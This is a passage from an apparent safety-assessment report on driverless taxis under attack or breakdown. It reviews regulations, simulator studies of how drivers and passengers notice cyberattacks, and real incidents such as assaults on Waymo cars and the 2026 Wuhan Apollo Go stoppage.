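Driving on is harder to justify when someone is standing in front of the car. One view is that the taxi must never put people outside it at risk, even to protect its passengers, because those people have not agreed to the ride, gain nothing from it and have no bodywork or seat belt to protect them. The taxi would also detect threats using sensors and models that an attacker may have fooled, so allowing it to drive at threatening people would give attackers a new way to hurt bystanders.

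A simple calculation supports this argument. Suppose one in every 1,000 people who stand in front of a taxi means harm, and software catches 95% of the dangerous people and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag about ten harmless people for every attacker. The harmless people might be drunk, lost, protesting peacefully or asking for help.

The opposing argument is that if people know the taxi never moves while someone stands in front of it, anyone can trap its passengers for as long as they like. A human driver who saw a man coming with a hammer would reverse, steer around him or edge away. The passengers gave up that ability by getting into a car without controls, so the company that took it away owes them a substitute. The person in the road can end the danger by stepping aside, which the passengers cannot do. On this view, banning all risk to people outside the car is also incoherent,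 because every ride puts them at some risk.

Both sides can accept a taxi that stops far enough back to leave room to turn out, keeps its doors locked from outside, and reverses or changes lanes when sensors confirm a clear path. These measures would let the car get away from one person blocking its front, but not from a crowd on all sides.

If the taxi is boxed in, the stricter rule is easier to justify for now, because pushing forward could kill someone and nobody knows how often the software would judge the threat correctly. That would change if tests showed that software, or a remote employee watching through the cameras, could recognise threats reliably. Even then, the taxi should only creep forward slowly enough to stop on contact.

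The European Commission's rules are compatible with this position. Under them, the protection of people outside the car "shall not be subordinated" to the protection of those inside. This bars the taxi from putting its passengers' safety above that of the person in the road, but it does not prevent the taxi from leaving through a clear gap.

### What the rules require

China deals most directly with a lost link. GB 44721-2026 is its first mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems in passenger and goods vehicles. The authorities issued it on 30 July 2026, according to the online guide *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026). The guide and Xinhua's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026) both report that it takes effect on 1 July 2027, so as of December 2026 it is final but not yet in force.

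The approval draft of June 2026 required the driving system to carry out a reasonable control strategy with its own onboard systems when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails, ifeng reports. The final text covers remote assistance, according to TechNode, and defines when a car must start a minimal risk manoeuvre and how to carry it out, according to Internet Info Agency's *China Issues First Mandatory National Standard for L3/L4 Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026). Internet Info Agency (2026) adds that new models must comply from the effective date, while models that already have approval have until 1 August 2028.

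Much depends on how "reasonable" is interpreted. A car can stop without outside help and still end up in a fast lane, as the Wuhan cars did. An earlier draft from February was more specific about Level 3. If the driver ignored a request to take over, the system had to be able to move the car somewhere it would not hinder traffic and stop it there, according to Caixin's *China Raises Safety Bar for Level 3 Autonomous Cars* (2026). An assessor can test this on a closed track by cutting the taxi's link on a mock ring road and just before a mock level crossing, then recording where the taxi stops.

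Local rules add to the national ones. According to the guide to Chinese standards, Shanghai's rules, in effect since 30 October 2026, require an operator to send staff to a stranded driverless test or demonstration car within 15 minutes. By default, each car must have its own remote safety officer, but the authorities can allow one officer for every three cars.

The European Commission's 2022 rules, since amended, require a car that can no longer drive to stop in the safest possible place, given the traffic and the road. The car should aim to brake no harder than 4 m/s² unless it has a severe failure. At that rate, a car travelling at 50 km/h stops in 24 m and 3.5 s once the brakes engage. The car must warn passengers and other road users that it is going to stop, and passengers must be able to request a stop.

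Under these rules, remote staff may not drive the car. Once it has stopped, they can ask it to move itself to a better spot nearby at up to 6 km/h, which would help in a blocked lane but is very slow on a level crossing. Chongqing's legislation, in force since November 2026, instead lets a safety officer take over remotely. The officer can then move the car when the software misreads the situation, but an attacker who breaks into the remote link also has more to gain.

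UN Regulation No. 185, on automated driving, is close to adoption. It will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties to the underlying agreement object within six months of 30 July 2026 (United Nations, 2026). Its central principle is that the system must drive at least as well as a competent and careful human (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*). The regulation relies more on the manufacturer's safety case and on monitoring cars in service than on pass/fail tests (GlobalAutoRegs).

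Monitoring may miss cars that stop in unsafe places. The UN texts use the term "mitigated risk condition" where others use "minimal risk condition". According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Annex 3-Failure to achieve an MRC* (2026), SAE pointed out in April 2026 that the UN draft did not require manufacturers to report a car that reached this condition in an unsafe place. The draft also did not define an unsafe place, so a taxi that stopped on a railway line could count as having reached the condition successfully.

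The United States has no federal performance standard for automated cars yet. The road safety regulator said in July 2026 that it was speeding up work on the first one, after warning of a pattern of driverless cars obstructing police and other emergency services, according to Streetsblog USA's opinion piece *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules* (2026). The piece argues that companies should have to demonstrate what a car does when its confidence drops, and that regulators should know which actions remote staff can authorise and how quickly someone can withdraw that power.

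States have moved faster, mostly in response to cars blocking emergency vehicles. California will fine companies whose cars block first responders for more than 30 minutes (Moon, 2026, *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*). Texas will require licences and emergency response plans (EMS1, 2026, *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents*). California's fine gives companies a reason to clear stranded cars quickly, but 30 minutes is far too long for passengers stopped in a fast lane.

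## Checking whether people aboard notice and whether a driver can take over

Many automated cars still carry someone who can steer and brake: the driver at Level 2, the person in the driver's seat at Level 3, and the safety officer in some robotaxis, such as the one on the Abu Dhabi ride during satellite interference. An assessor who counts on that person as a safeguard needs to know whether they notice a problem, understand it, act in time and drive well afterwards, because a failure at any of these steps can defeat the safeguard.

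### Seeing an altered sign and trusting the car anyway

In *Human Drivers' Situation Awareness of Autonomous Driving Under Physical-world Attacks* (2023), Zhang, Chen and Xiong surveyed 100 US car owners online. Participants saw a clean stop sign, an altered one, a clean road and a road with the dirty patch that Sato, Shen and colleagues designed to push a car out of its lane. They rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that they could see the sign or the lane lines, that a self-driving car's AI would detect them, and that a human or the AI would drive on safely.

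People rated the altered images lower than the clean ones, so they saw the difference. They also rated the AI lower than human drivers. But their average rating of the AI on altered images was above 4, the neutral point, and they were more confident in it on the dirty road than at the altered sign. Their confidence was misplaced for the road patch, at least with the system that Sato, Shen and colleagues attacked. It was less clearly misplaced for the sign, since most sticker attacks failed on the production cars that Wang, Xie and colleagues tested.

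Each person then watched one of two simulated drives, each about 11 seconds long. In the dirty-road video, the car swerved into an oncoming truck. Of the 43 people who saw it, 28 blamed a fault or confusion in the AI, and several took the patch for ice or water. In the other video, the car overran the altered stop sign without crashing. Of the 57 people who saw it, 54 wrote that the car had stopped, and only three mentioned that someone had tampered with the sign. On average, neither group believed the event was an attack.

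Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that so few people may have noticed the sign because of its size and angle in the video. The survey is therefore better evidence of how people explain a failure than of how many would notice one from the driver's seat. Respondents drew their explanations from ordinary driving, where ice is more common than sabotage.

After the dirty-road video, 34 of the 43 viewers wanted an alert, but only 11 wanted the car to ask the driver to take over. After the stop-sign video, 25 of the 57 viewers seemed not to understand why a driver would need to take over, even though the question mentioned a stop sign violation.

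Researchers who design attacks often measure how inconspicuous an altered sign is by calculating how much the image has changed. In *Avara*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared such measures with what 60 people perceived in virtual reality, using a headset that tracked their eyes. The measures did not reflect what drivers noticed. The light projected onto a sign in the *SLAP* attack drew much more attention than stickers like those Eykholt and colleagues used. An assessor should therefore test visibility with people.

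### Following false directions

A false position leaves no visible sign on the road. In a 2018 experiment, 20 people in the United States and 20 in China drove through Budapest in a driving game, following directions from a phone. The researchers fed the phone false positions that led drivers to the wrong place. Participants believed they were testing simulation software. They drove the same route up to four times, starting on a rainy night and ending on a clear day, so that clues to the attack became easier to see.

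Of the 40 participants, 38 completed all four drives without recognising the attack and ended up at the wrong destination. The other two noticed that the phone showed a local road while they were on a highway. One of them also saw a petrol station and street names that didn't match the map. Almost everyone noticed that the phone lost its signal for about 30 seconds at the start of the attack, but they kept driving. Nearly all had experienced faulty satellite navigation before, and only eight could explain what spoofing was.

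Two of the 40 people recognised the attack, so the true share could be as high as about 17%. The US participants rated their use of navigation at 7.85 out of 10 in unfamiliar places and 4.55 in familiar ones, so the share could be even higher on familiar roads. But the participants were steering and therefore looking at the road, and someone reading in a Level 3 car would see fewer of the clues.

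### A missing signal and a ransom demand

Interference can also affect the information a car gives its driver without affecting how it drives. Payre, Perelló-March and Birrell (2023) tested this in *Under pressure*, using a Level 3 simulator with a moving base. They recruited 38 people, of whom 37 completed the study. Participants turned on the automation on a motorway and worked on a word-search puzzle, which kept their eyes off the road. The car never issued a takeover request, but they could take over at any time.

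Each participant experienced three 12-minute drives in varying order. One had no failure. Another had a silent failure, in which the turn signals did not come on when the car overtook. The third had an explicit failure, in which a ransomware message filled the central screen as the car began to overtake. The message addressed the participant by name and demanded £200 in bitcoin to release their personal data. The automation drove equally well in all three.

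Nobody took over in the drive without a failure. The table gives the results for the other two drives, excluding five people in the silent condition and four in the ransomware condition whose data the simulator failed to record. The time and variation figures are medians for the minute after the failure. Steering variation is the standard deviation of the steering wheel angle.

| Measure | Missing signals, took over | Missing signals, left automation on | Ransomware, took over | Ransomware, left automation on |
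|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 6 | 26 | 9 | 24 |
| Time driving by hand | 17 s | 0 s | 34 s | 0 s |
| Steering variation | 13.2 | 7.8 | 13.8 | 4.3 |
| Speed variation | 1.35 | 4.66 | 3.37 | 3.94 |
| Crashes | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The difference between six and nine takeovers was not statistically significant. If the true rates matched the observed 19% and 27%, a study with two separate groups would need about 380 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The ransomware had a clearer effect on whether people returned to the puzzle, with 24 doing so afterwards, compared with 32 after the missing signals.

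Only one of the six people who took over after the silent failure said they had noticed the missing signals. The other five may have reacted to something else, such as the overtaking itself, so their takeovers don't show that they detected the failure.

Scores on the Situational Trust Scale did not differ significantly between the three drives. Within each failure condition, people who took over reported less trust than those who did not. Payre and colleagues conclude that the failures reduced trust, but the scores could be explained equally well if people who already trusted the car less were more likely to take over.

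The steering result has a similar problem. People who took over steered less smoothly than the automation, but nobody took over without an attack, so the researchers had no attack-free takeovers for comparison. Some of the extra steering probably comes from ordinary human driving or from taking control while overtaking. Speed was steadier among those who took over after the missing signals, perhaps because they held the speed at which they took control.

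One person took over from a car that was driving normally and crashed about four seconds after the ransomware appeared. One crash in nine takeovers is too little data to estimate a rate, but it shows that a takeover can cause an accident. An assessor who counts every takeover as a success would have recorded this one as a correct response.

In *How System Failures and Ransomwares Affect Drivers' Trust and Attitudes*, Payre, Perelló-March and colleagues (2022) analysed what the same participants said when asked whether they had noticed anything abnormal. Some took the message for spam or a display fault. Others weren't sure whether someone had hacked the screen or the driving system, or whether the car would let them take control. They worried more about safety than about their data, although a few regarded it as the carmaker's problem, and some said the attack didn't feel real.

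The researchers propose a warning system, independent of the hacked screen, that uses sound and images to tell the driver whether the automation still works. This would address the confusion that participants described, provided that an attacker who controls the screen can't also control the warning. The researchers did not test the system in this experiment.

### Noticing an attack without stopping

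In her Colorado State University master's thesis, *Evaluating Factors That Impact Situation Awareness and Takeover Responses During Cyberattacks*, Aliebrahimi (2022) tested 20 people in a driving simulator with Level 2 automation. She told them the study was about automated driving and did not mention cybersecurity. Each person took four drives at 55 mph (89 km/h), with a different attack in the last minute of each drive.

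| Attack | Noticed, out of 20 | Stopped, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Bright light flashing on the windscreen | 19 | 13 |
| Stop sign with stickers, which the car ignored | 15 | 10 |
| Instrument panel going dark repeatedly | 19 | 0 |
| Traffic lights changing every two seconds | 19 | 14 |

Across the 80 drives, people noticed the attack in 72 and stopped in 37. In 34 drives they did nothing, and nine of those ended in a crash. Seven people noticed the light flashing on the windscreen and still let the car continue towards a pedestrian, although the light hid the road from them.

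The number of participants who noticed may be too high. Aliebrahimi asked a multiple-choice question after each drive, and for the stop sign one of the options was that the sign had physically changed. That option could have prompted people to choose it if they had seen something odd without thinking about it, and a guess had a one-in-three chance of being right. After the first drive, participants also knew to expect such questions.

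Aliebrahimi counted how many drivers stopped, treating a complete stop as the safest reaction to all four attacks. That makes sense when the road is hidden or the car has ignored a stop sign. When the instrument panel goes dark in moving traffic, pulling over or watching more closely might be safer. No driver stopped for the dark panel, which is evidence that drivers don't see it as an emergency, and they may be right.

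People who knew more about cybersecurity scored higher on situation awareness in some drives. In a sample of 20 people, seven of 28 comparisons were significant, more than the one or two expected by chance. But no measure of knowledge was significantly related to awareness in more than two of the four drives, and one reported result is inconsistent with its test statistic. Awareness scores also didn't match what people did. The average was lower in the traffic-light drive, where most people stopped, than in the instrument-panel drive, where nobody did.

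### How many seconds a driver has

Some attacks happen too fast for even an alert driver to respond. The dirty-road patch pushed the simulated car out of its lane in 0.9 seconds on average. In *Investigating drivers' responses to cyber-attacks while conducting non-driving related tasks*, Ban and Jeon (2025) measured how quickly people respond to warnings of an attack. They tested 45 people aged 20 to 35 in a Level 4 simulator, in three groups of 15. One group had no task, one typed on a laptop, and one typed while playing a spoken word game. When a beep and a message announced a problem, such as a changed destination or a frozen screen, participants responded by pressing a pedal.

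| Group | Situation awareness, out of 100 | Response time |
|---|---|---|
| No task | 84 | 3.8 s |
| Typing | 29 | 4.6 s |
| Typing and word game | 30 | 4.6 s |

Everyone pressed the pedal, but at 50 km/h a car travels 53 m in 3.8 seconds and 64 m in 4.6 seconds. A driver who waited for the beep would react too late to the patch, whether or not they were typing. Even the group with no task was slower than the 2.15-second average that Ban and Jeon cite from an analysis of ordinary takeovers, perhaps because a message about hacking takes longer to understand than a request to take over.

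In the teaching model of a false satellite position, the drift lasts 16 seconds. That gives even a distracted person time to respond to a warning, but only if some check detects the drift. For slow attacks like this one, an assessor should concentrate on whether the driver notices, and for the patch, on whether anyone could act in time.

Warnings can also hold a driver's attention too long. Ban and Jeon report that, in related work on the ransomware experiment, some drivers looked at the message for more than 12 seconds. At the typical speed of about 61 mph in that simulator, the car would have travelled more than 320 m in that time.

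A driver can press a pedal and still not be driving safely. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) rates reaction time separately from how well drivers think they took over and how well they actually did. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026) focuses on the first seconds after the handover, when the driver is still adjusting and the risk is higher. The ransomware crash happened in those first seconds.

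*Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025) simulated attacks together with interventions by drivers and by the car's automatic safety functions. Timely interventions by both helped prevent accidents, but some conflicted with others. Tests of whether a driver can take over should therefore keep the emergency braking and steering functions switched on, as they would be on the road.

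### Training, warnings and explanations

Parker, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *How do drivers respond to vehicle cyberattacks?*, compared ways of preparing drivers by dividing 32 people aged 18 to 26 into four groups, which received training, warnings, both or neither. In about ten minutes of training, participants learned about the dangers of attacks on vehicles and were asked what they would do in situations such as the car changing lanes by itself. Every group then drove a simulated loop with a 35 mph limit and met three events in the same order: false emergency sirens, false warning lights on the dashboard, and sudden lane changes controlled by the experimenter.

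Warnings appeared about five seconds after each event began. People looked at them, but those who received only warnings were not significantly more likely to pull over than those who received nothing. Training multiplied the odds of pulling over by about 6.6, and training with warnings multiplied them by about 52. For example, if 20% of people pulled over without training or warnings, about 62% would with training and 93% with both.

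The size of the effect is very uncertain because each group had eight people. The factor for training could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 24. Each person also contributed three drives, which are not independent.

The warnings and the training gave people different instructions, which may explain much of the result. For the sirens and dashboard lights, the warning mentioned only possible distraction and reduced comfort and convenience. Only the message for the lane changes told drivers to slow down and prepare to pull over. Drivers who kept driving after reading the milder warning had arguably understood it correctly. Ban and Jeon describe a 2024 experiment at Level 3 that used the same four conditions and also found that training helped and that warnings alone were often insufficient.

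Pulling over isn't always a successful response either. Some participants pulled over for the false sirens, drove on when the sound stopped, and pulled over again when it restarted. This was reasonable, because a driver should make way for a siren that may be real, but it would let an attacker stop the car repeatedly using only sound.

Other researchers are trying to help drivers foresee failures that produce no warning. *From Awareness to Intent* (2026) tested displays intended to improve drivers' situation awareness during these silent failures, in different lighting and with hazards that were easier or harder to see. The researchers recorded brain and muscle signals and collected questionnaire answers. Their models suggest that the displays could improve takeovers indirectly, by improving situation awareness, though they limit this conclusion to their own simulator. If the models are right,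 situation awareness is worth measuring even in a test of takeovers.

Explanations from the car may help with some attacks more than others, according to preliminary results from Li, Gao and colleagues (2025). Their Penn State University poster, *Enhance Human Driver Situation Awareness of Adversarial Attacks in Automated Driving Systems*, describes a study that varied the type of attack and whether the Level 3 system gave explanations. The summary gives no figures or number of participants. Penn State also plans to study where in the car such information should appear.

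A car can explain a problem only if it detects one. If its software misses an altered stop sign, the car can't give an explanation unless the map or another sensor contradicts the camera. In a test, an experimenter can write an accurate explanation for an attack that the real car would not detect, which makes explanations look more useful than they would be on the road.

### Weaknesses in the experiments

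The average age of participants was 20 in the training experiment, 23 in the handover study and 25 in the Level 4 simulator. Attention and reaction times change with age, so these results may not apply to a 70-year-old. None of the experiments tested professional safety drivers, who have far more practice but also spend long hours watching a car that rarely needs them to take over.

Participants often had reason to expect something to go wrong. The Colorado drivers faced an attack in every drive, and the trained drivers had just completed a lesson on cyberattacks. People tend to respond faster to events they expect, so these experiments probably overstate how well drivers cope. The satellite experiment avoided this problem by hiding its purpose from participants, almost none of whom recognised the attack.

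The lack of danger could distort results in either direction. Some people ignored the ransomware because it was only a simulation, but they might have taken over in a real car. In the satellite experiment, one participant said that nobody fears a crash in a game. Ban and Jeon also had participants do their task for only about two minutes, but someone on a real journey could be absorbed or asleep for much longer.

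A sounder test would give each person a long, uneventful drive and then one surprise, and would count only the first response. Some participants should meet an ordinary fault with the same symptoms, and others should be asked to take over while the car is working normally. The group asked to take over would show how well people steer after any handover, which Payre and colleagues could not measure. The tester should decide in advance the best response to each event, which may be to leave the automation on if it is driving well. If an attack could be dangerous, a closed track with dummy obstacles and a second set of controls for the experimenter would be more like real driving than a simulator.

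The samples were also small. None of 20 drivers stopped when the instrument panel went dark, but the true share of drivers who would stop could still be as high as 14%.

### What applies to a passenger without a wheel

Of these findings, those on noticing attacks probably carry over best to taxi passengers. Car owners who watch the road still attributed an attack to ice or a software fault, so a passenger looking at a phone in the back is unlikely to do better. A passenger on the reference ride could follow the route on a phone, but a false satellite signal strong enough to mislead the taxi might mislead the phone too. Street names and landmarks would be more reliable clues for passengers who know the area.

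The confusion over the ransomware should also carry over, since it was about the meaning of the message rather than how to drive. Passengers without a steering wheel or instruments to check, like those in Alam and colleagues' simulated robotaxi, may have even more trouble telling whether the car is still safe.

The takeover rates, steering results and effects of training mostly don't apply to passengers in driverless taxis. Passengers can't steer, so their poor steering could not cause a crash like the ransomware one. Few riders would complete ten minutes of training before a taxi trip, and the training would have to teach them to press a button instead of pulling over.

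The Level 4 response times are the closest guide to how quickly a passenger might press it. But they measure only the time between a beep and a pedal press, and the experimenters had told participants to watch for alerts. After the passenger pressed it, the taxi on the reference ride would need more time to find a place to stop.

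## Judging how passengers without controls respond

Passengers in a driverless taxi cannot brake or steer, so an assessor has to look at how safe they feel, whom they call, whether they stay in the car and whether they ride again. Alam and colleagues used a simulator to study how safe passengers feel. The best evidence on behaviour comes from people who sat through real attacks and breakdowns.

### Three rides in a simulated robotaxi

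Alam and colleagues recruited 50 people and sat each in the front passenger seat of a full-size car cockpit with a 220-degree display. The simulated taxi drove a five-mile route through a three-dimensional model of Coventry, England. Passengers started the trip and followed it on a 17-inch tablet, which also had an SOS function.

Each participant took three rides of 10 to 12 minutes. One was normal. On another, the taxi changed its route without telling the passenger. On the remaining ride, the tablet froze and then displayed a message demanding payment to resume the trip. The researchers varied the order of the rides and triggered each event early or late, so that participants could not easily predict it. After each ride, participants answered questions on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

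| Average score out of 5 | Normal ride | Route change | Ransomware screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived safety | 3.78 | 2.64 | 2.29 |
| Trust | 3.42 | 2.79 | 2.62 |
| Confidence in privacy | 3.52 | 2.88 | 2.34 |
| Perceived risk | 2.57 | 3.50 | 3.71 |
| Intention to use | 2.98 | 2.21 | 1.92 |

Every score was significantly worse after either attack than after the normal ride. But even after the normal ride, intention to use averaged just under 3, the neutral point, so these passengers were undecided about robotaxis before any attack.

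Alam and colleagues call the route change a "passive" attack and the ransomware an "active" one. In computer security, a passive attack usually means eavesdropping without changing anything, but here someone diverted the taxi. The attacks differed in that the route change was silent and the ransomware was explicit.

The researchers also report different F values in the paper's text and table. An F value compares how much scores differ between rides with how much they vary for other reasons, and a larger value is stronger evidence of an effect. The text lists 31.74 for trust and 69.54 for privacy, while the table lists 60.53 for trust and 31.74 for privacy. The table's privacy figure must be wrong, because the published averages and standard deviations cannot produce an F value below about 39 for privacy. Either trust figure is possible. The error doesn't change the conclusions, because any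 F value above about 7.4 would be significant at the 0.1% level.

### Why trust and perceived safety moved differently

Passengers felt significantly less safe after the ransomware than after the route change, but their trust was not significantly lower. Alam and colleagues suggest that once trust is damaged, a worse event hardly lowers it further in the short term, and that a conspicuous failure upsets people more than a quiet one.

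The questions may explain part of the difference. The trust questions came from the Situational Trust Scale, which mostly measures how well people think the car judged and handled an event. The safety questions also covered how comfortable people felt without a driver. A ransom demand gives passengers little information about the car's driving but good reason to feel uneasy. The demand also took over the tablet that held the SOS function, which may have left them feeling cut off.

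It is also possible that trust and perceived safety behaved in much the same way. The gap between the attacks was 0.17 points for trust and 0.35 for perceived safety, but trust scores varied less from person to person, so the gaps were similar in standard deviations, at about 0.3 and 0.4. The researchers did not compare the two gaps directly. The published figures are consistent with a true gap in trust of anywhere from about zero to 0.4 points, so an assessor should not assume that a silent diversion reduces trust as much as a ransom demand does.

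Alam and colleagues do not report how many passengers noticed the route change or what they thought had caused it. Because the order varied, some passengers experienced the change before they had seen the normal route and could have mistaken it for an ordinary detour. If so, the average understates how much the change disturbed the people who did notice.

The sample was also narrow. Sixty-two per cent of the participants were aged 21 to 30, and 80% had a master's degree or doctorate. All had a driving licence, so the sample did not include people who cannot drive, who may depend on robotaxis more than anyone.

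### Attacks on occupied taxis

In January 2026, Doug Fulop and two other passengers were riding through San Francisco when a man crossed in front of their Waymo, turned back and began screaming at them. He punched the windows, tried to lift the car and yelled that he wanted to kill them for giving money to a robot, Griffith reported in The New York Times. The passengers called 911 and Waymo's support line. Support staff said they would not direct the car away while someone was standing nearby, and that the passengers would be fine with the doors locked. Fulop thought it was too dangerous to get out and run because the man was trying to open the doors.

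After about six minutes, bystanders began cheering the man on. This distracted him, and he moved far enough away for the car to leave. The police arrived shortly afterwards. A Waymo spokesperson called the attack rare and said support staff had stayed on the phone throughout. Fulop stopped using Waymo for a time and said he would avoid it at night unless the company changed its policy.

The attack on Sherman Watson, also in San Francisco, did more damage. At about 3:30 a.m. on 9 May 2026, his Waymo was at a red light when a man in a hooded top grabbed the front bumper, according to World Journal's *Waymo乘客凌晨遭襲受困 自駕計程車安全再受考驗*, which retells a San Francisco Chronicle interview. He and a second man took turns hitting the windscreen with stick-like objects until it cracked in front of Watson, who was in the front passenger seat. A remote employee had noticed that the car was not moving and decided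 to call the police, but could not tell Watson when they would arrive. Watson asked the staff to move the car, but they refused because the men were blocking it. He then called 911 himself while pleading for help over the intercom.

Watson was trapped for about 10 minutes and had no way to sound the horn (Barmann, 2026, *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*). He reported a possible cut from the glass and sought therapy, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1599*.

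Other passengers felt that the car had protected them during similar events. In Los Angeles in May 2025, five men on e-bikes surrounded Anders Sorman-Nilsson's Waymo, banged on the windows and demanded that he open up. He stayed inside, and after about five minutes they gave up. He told Griffith that a human driver might have panicked, made things worse or made him hand over his wallet. Knowing that the car's cameras were recording the men also reassured him.

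In 2024, two men stood in front of Amina Green's Waymo in San Francisco and asked for her phone number while she told them to move. The car's screen displayed a message that help was coming, and Waymo's staff contacted her several times during and after the incident, according to KQED. She later wrote that she had felt like a "sitting duck", but she still considered Waymo safer than ride-hailing, where some drivers had watched videos while driving or made her uncomfortable.

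A man in Denver has attacked Waymos at least 30 times since September 2026, trapping them with his own car and orange traffic cones and throwing eggs at them, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *A man in Denver has trapped and egged Waymo cars 30 times*. Jeff Hunley was inside one of the cars and filmed the attack on his phone. He said he was "more shocked than scared", felt safe in the car and doubted that the man had noticed him.

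The men who attacked Fulop's and Watson's cars came close to getting in. Fulop was sure a window would have broken if the man had kept hitting the same one, and Watson watched his windscreen crack. Sorman-Nilsson's windows held, and nobody tried to reach Hunley. This fits the idea that passengers feel safe as long as the car's body seems able to keep an attacker out, but five people are too few to test it.

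The operators' cameras are only reassuring if passengers can use the recordings. Waymo refused Watson's request for footage of the attack. Barmann reports that the police classified the attack as "malicious mischief" and could not seek a warrant for the footage unless Waymo wanted to press charges.

In Denver, prosecutors initially found no crime because the cars had suffered no damage. *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that they have since begun collecting evidence of possible damage and looking for a legal way to stop the man. Waymo called all vandalism unacceptable and said it works with the police. In both cities, the legal response depended mainly on harm to the car, so an assessor who relies on police records will probably miss much of the harm to passengers.

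In the risk table, a person blocking the reference taxi scored 4, or 5 if the person attacks the passengers. The San Francisco cases support the higher score. The attacks on Fulop, Watson and Sorman-Nilsson lasted between five and 10 minutes, which is a realistic duration for a test, and the police reached Fulop only after the attacker had moved away. Whether the cars should have driven off depends on the risk to the people outside, but an operator's plan for such attacks has to work during those first minutes.

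### The Wuhan stoppage

The largest breakdown with passengers aboard happened in Wuhan on 31 March 2026. Police began receiving reports of stalled Baidu Apollo Go taxis at around 8:57 p.m. (Zhang, 2026, *Apollo Go autonomous vehicles stall in Wuhan, causing traffic disruption*). The police put the number at more than 100, while ifeng gives 80 to 100.

One passenger's taxi stopped just after a corner, and the screen displayed a message that it had malfunctioned and staff would arrive within five minutes. When nobody came, the passenger pressed the SOS button and was told that staff were on their way. The passenger then opened the door and left, according to the Los Angeles Times. On the ring roads, some passengers could open the doors but were afraid to step into the traffic, so they called the police, according to Reuters.

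A passenger named Lu spent nearly two hours in a taxi in the middle of the Third Ring Road, with lorries passing on both sides. City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers* reports that he filmed the rear-seat screen repeatedly cutting off his calls for help. According to Jiemian News' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, an automated voice in the car cited a "network issue" after about 30 minutes, while the app still showed the trip as active. ifeng's August report describes a passenger who called customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered.

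Police said everyone got out safely and nobody was injured. Baidu did not respond to a request for comment, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Passengers in Wuhan could not immediately choose whether to ride again, because Apollo Go suspended its service there on 1 April. By 3 August the service was running again in three districts.

The emergency button, the screen and the phone line all led to the same overwhelmed operator. An assessor who counted them as three safeguards would have overestimated the protection, because a single event made all three fail.

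### Faults in moving cars

In May 2026, Elliot Slade and his fiancée were riding in a Waymo on a highway towards San Francisco when it reached a construction zone where the lanes merged. The car tried to merge, then drove through the cones and accelerated along the closed lane for roughly 20 seconds. Slade said it was going 70 mph (113 km/h). At that speed, it would have covered about 600 m.

A highway patrol car followed, with officers shouting at the Waymo to stop. The couple could not reach anyone at Waymo and thought they were going to die, according to CBS News' *San Francisco man recalls being inside Waymo*. A representative came on the line only after the car had left the highway and pulled over on a residential street. She asked whether they wanted to continue the journey, but they got out and took an Uber home.

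Waymo offered Slade three free rides worth up to $40 each and paused its freeway service while it updated its software. According to ABC7 Los Angeles' *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026), it also recalled the software of almost 4,000 cars, and records list seven such cases on Bay Area roads in a single day. About a month later, Slade had taken one more Waymo ride, which frightened him, and he did not want to take another.

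*Waymo passenger nearly misses his flight after car drives in circles* (Bacon, 2025) describes a milder fault, similar to the simulator's route change. In December 2024, Mike Johns was on his way to the airport in Phoenix when his Waymo began circling a car park. It made eight loops by his count, and he felt dizzy by the fourth. He did not call anyone. Waymo's staff noticed the problem and called him through the car, but they said they could not control it and asked him to use the app. Waymo said the delay was five minutes. Johns caught his flight and said he might use the service again after talking to the company.

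Johns said he felt as if someone were pranking him. Zhang, Chen and Xiong surveyed car owners, and most of those who saw the dirty-road attack made the opposite mistake by blaming the AI. Passengers' beliefs about the cause are therefore weak evidence, and an operator should check the car's logs before calling an incident an attack or a fault.

### Staying in or getting out

Most of the passengers in these incidents stayed in the car, but for different reasons. Fulop feared the man outside, while the passengers on Wuhan's ring roads feared the traffic. Crossing a 3.5 m lane at walking pace takes about three seconds, during which a lorry at 80 km/h covers 65 m. Staying in a stopped car on a fast road is not safe either, as the rear-end crashes in Wuhan showed.

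Waymo advises passengers to stay inside when someone approaches or attacks the car, unless they urgently need to get out. *SF couple describes feeling 'trapped' riding in Waymo driverless car* (Pena, 2024) reports that the company gave this advice to Robert Moreno after a man tried to cover the sensors of his Waymo in San Francisco in February 2024. Moreno and his husband had not known whether it was safe to get out at night in heavy rain. Moreno tapped the support button, staff spoke to the couple, and the man left within minutes. Moreno blamed the city's problems, not Waymo.

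Getting out can make things worse. In another San Francisco incident, a bystander told Gazetteer SF that passengers got out of a Waymo and were then locked out. An assessor should therefore check whether passengers can get back in if they leave a car while their trip still seems to be under way.

Some passengers also believe that they cannot get out. IBTimes UK's *Passengers Say They Were Trapped In Driverless Taxi Stopped Mid-Street* gives two accounts of an incident in Austin in 2025. Becky Navarro said that her Waymo stopped on an expressway and would not let her and her companions out, although its screen was telling them to leave. Waymo replied that they had pressed the pull-over button, that the car had stopped beside a pavement on a 30 mph road, and that they could have left at any time by pulling the handle twice, once to unlock the door and once to open it. Even if Waymo is right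 about the door, it is of little use to frightened passengers who cannot work out how to open it. An assessor can test this by asking people who have never used the car to open the door while an alarm is sounding.

### What questionnaires miss and what anecdotes cannot show

Both in the simulator and on real streets, a driverless ride that goes wrong makes many passengers feel unsafe and can put them off the service. But Fulop, Watson and Lu spent their time trying to get help, which the simulator questionnaire could not capture. Alam and colleagues included an SOS function on their tablet but do not report whether anyone used it. They plan to add behavioural and physiological measures in later work.

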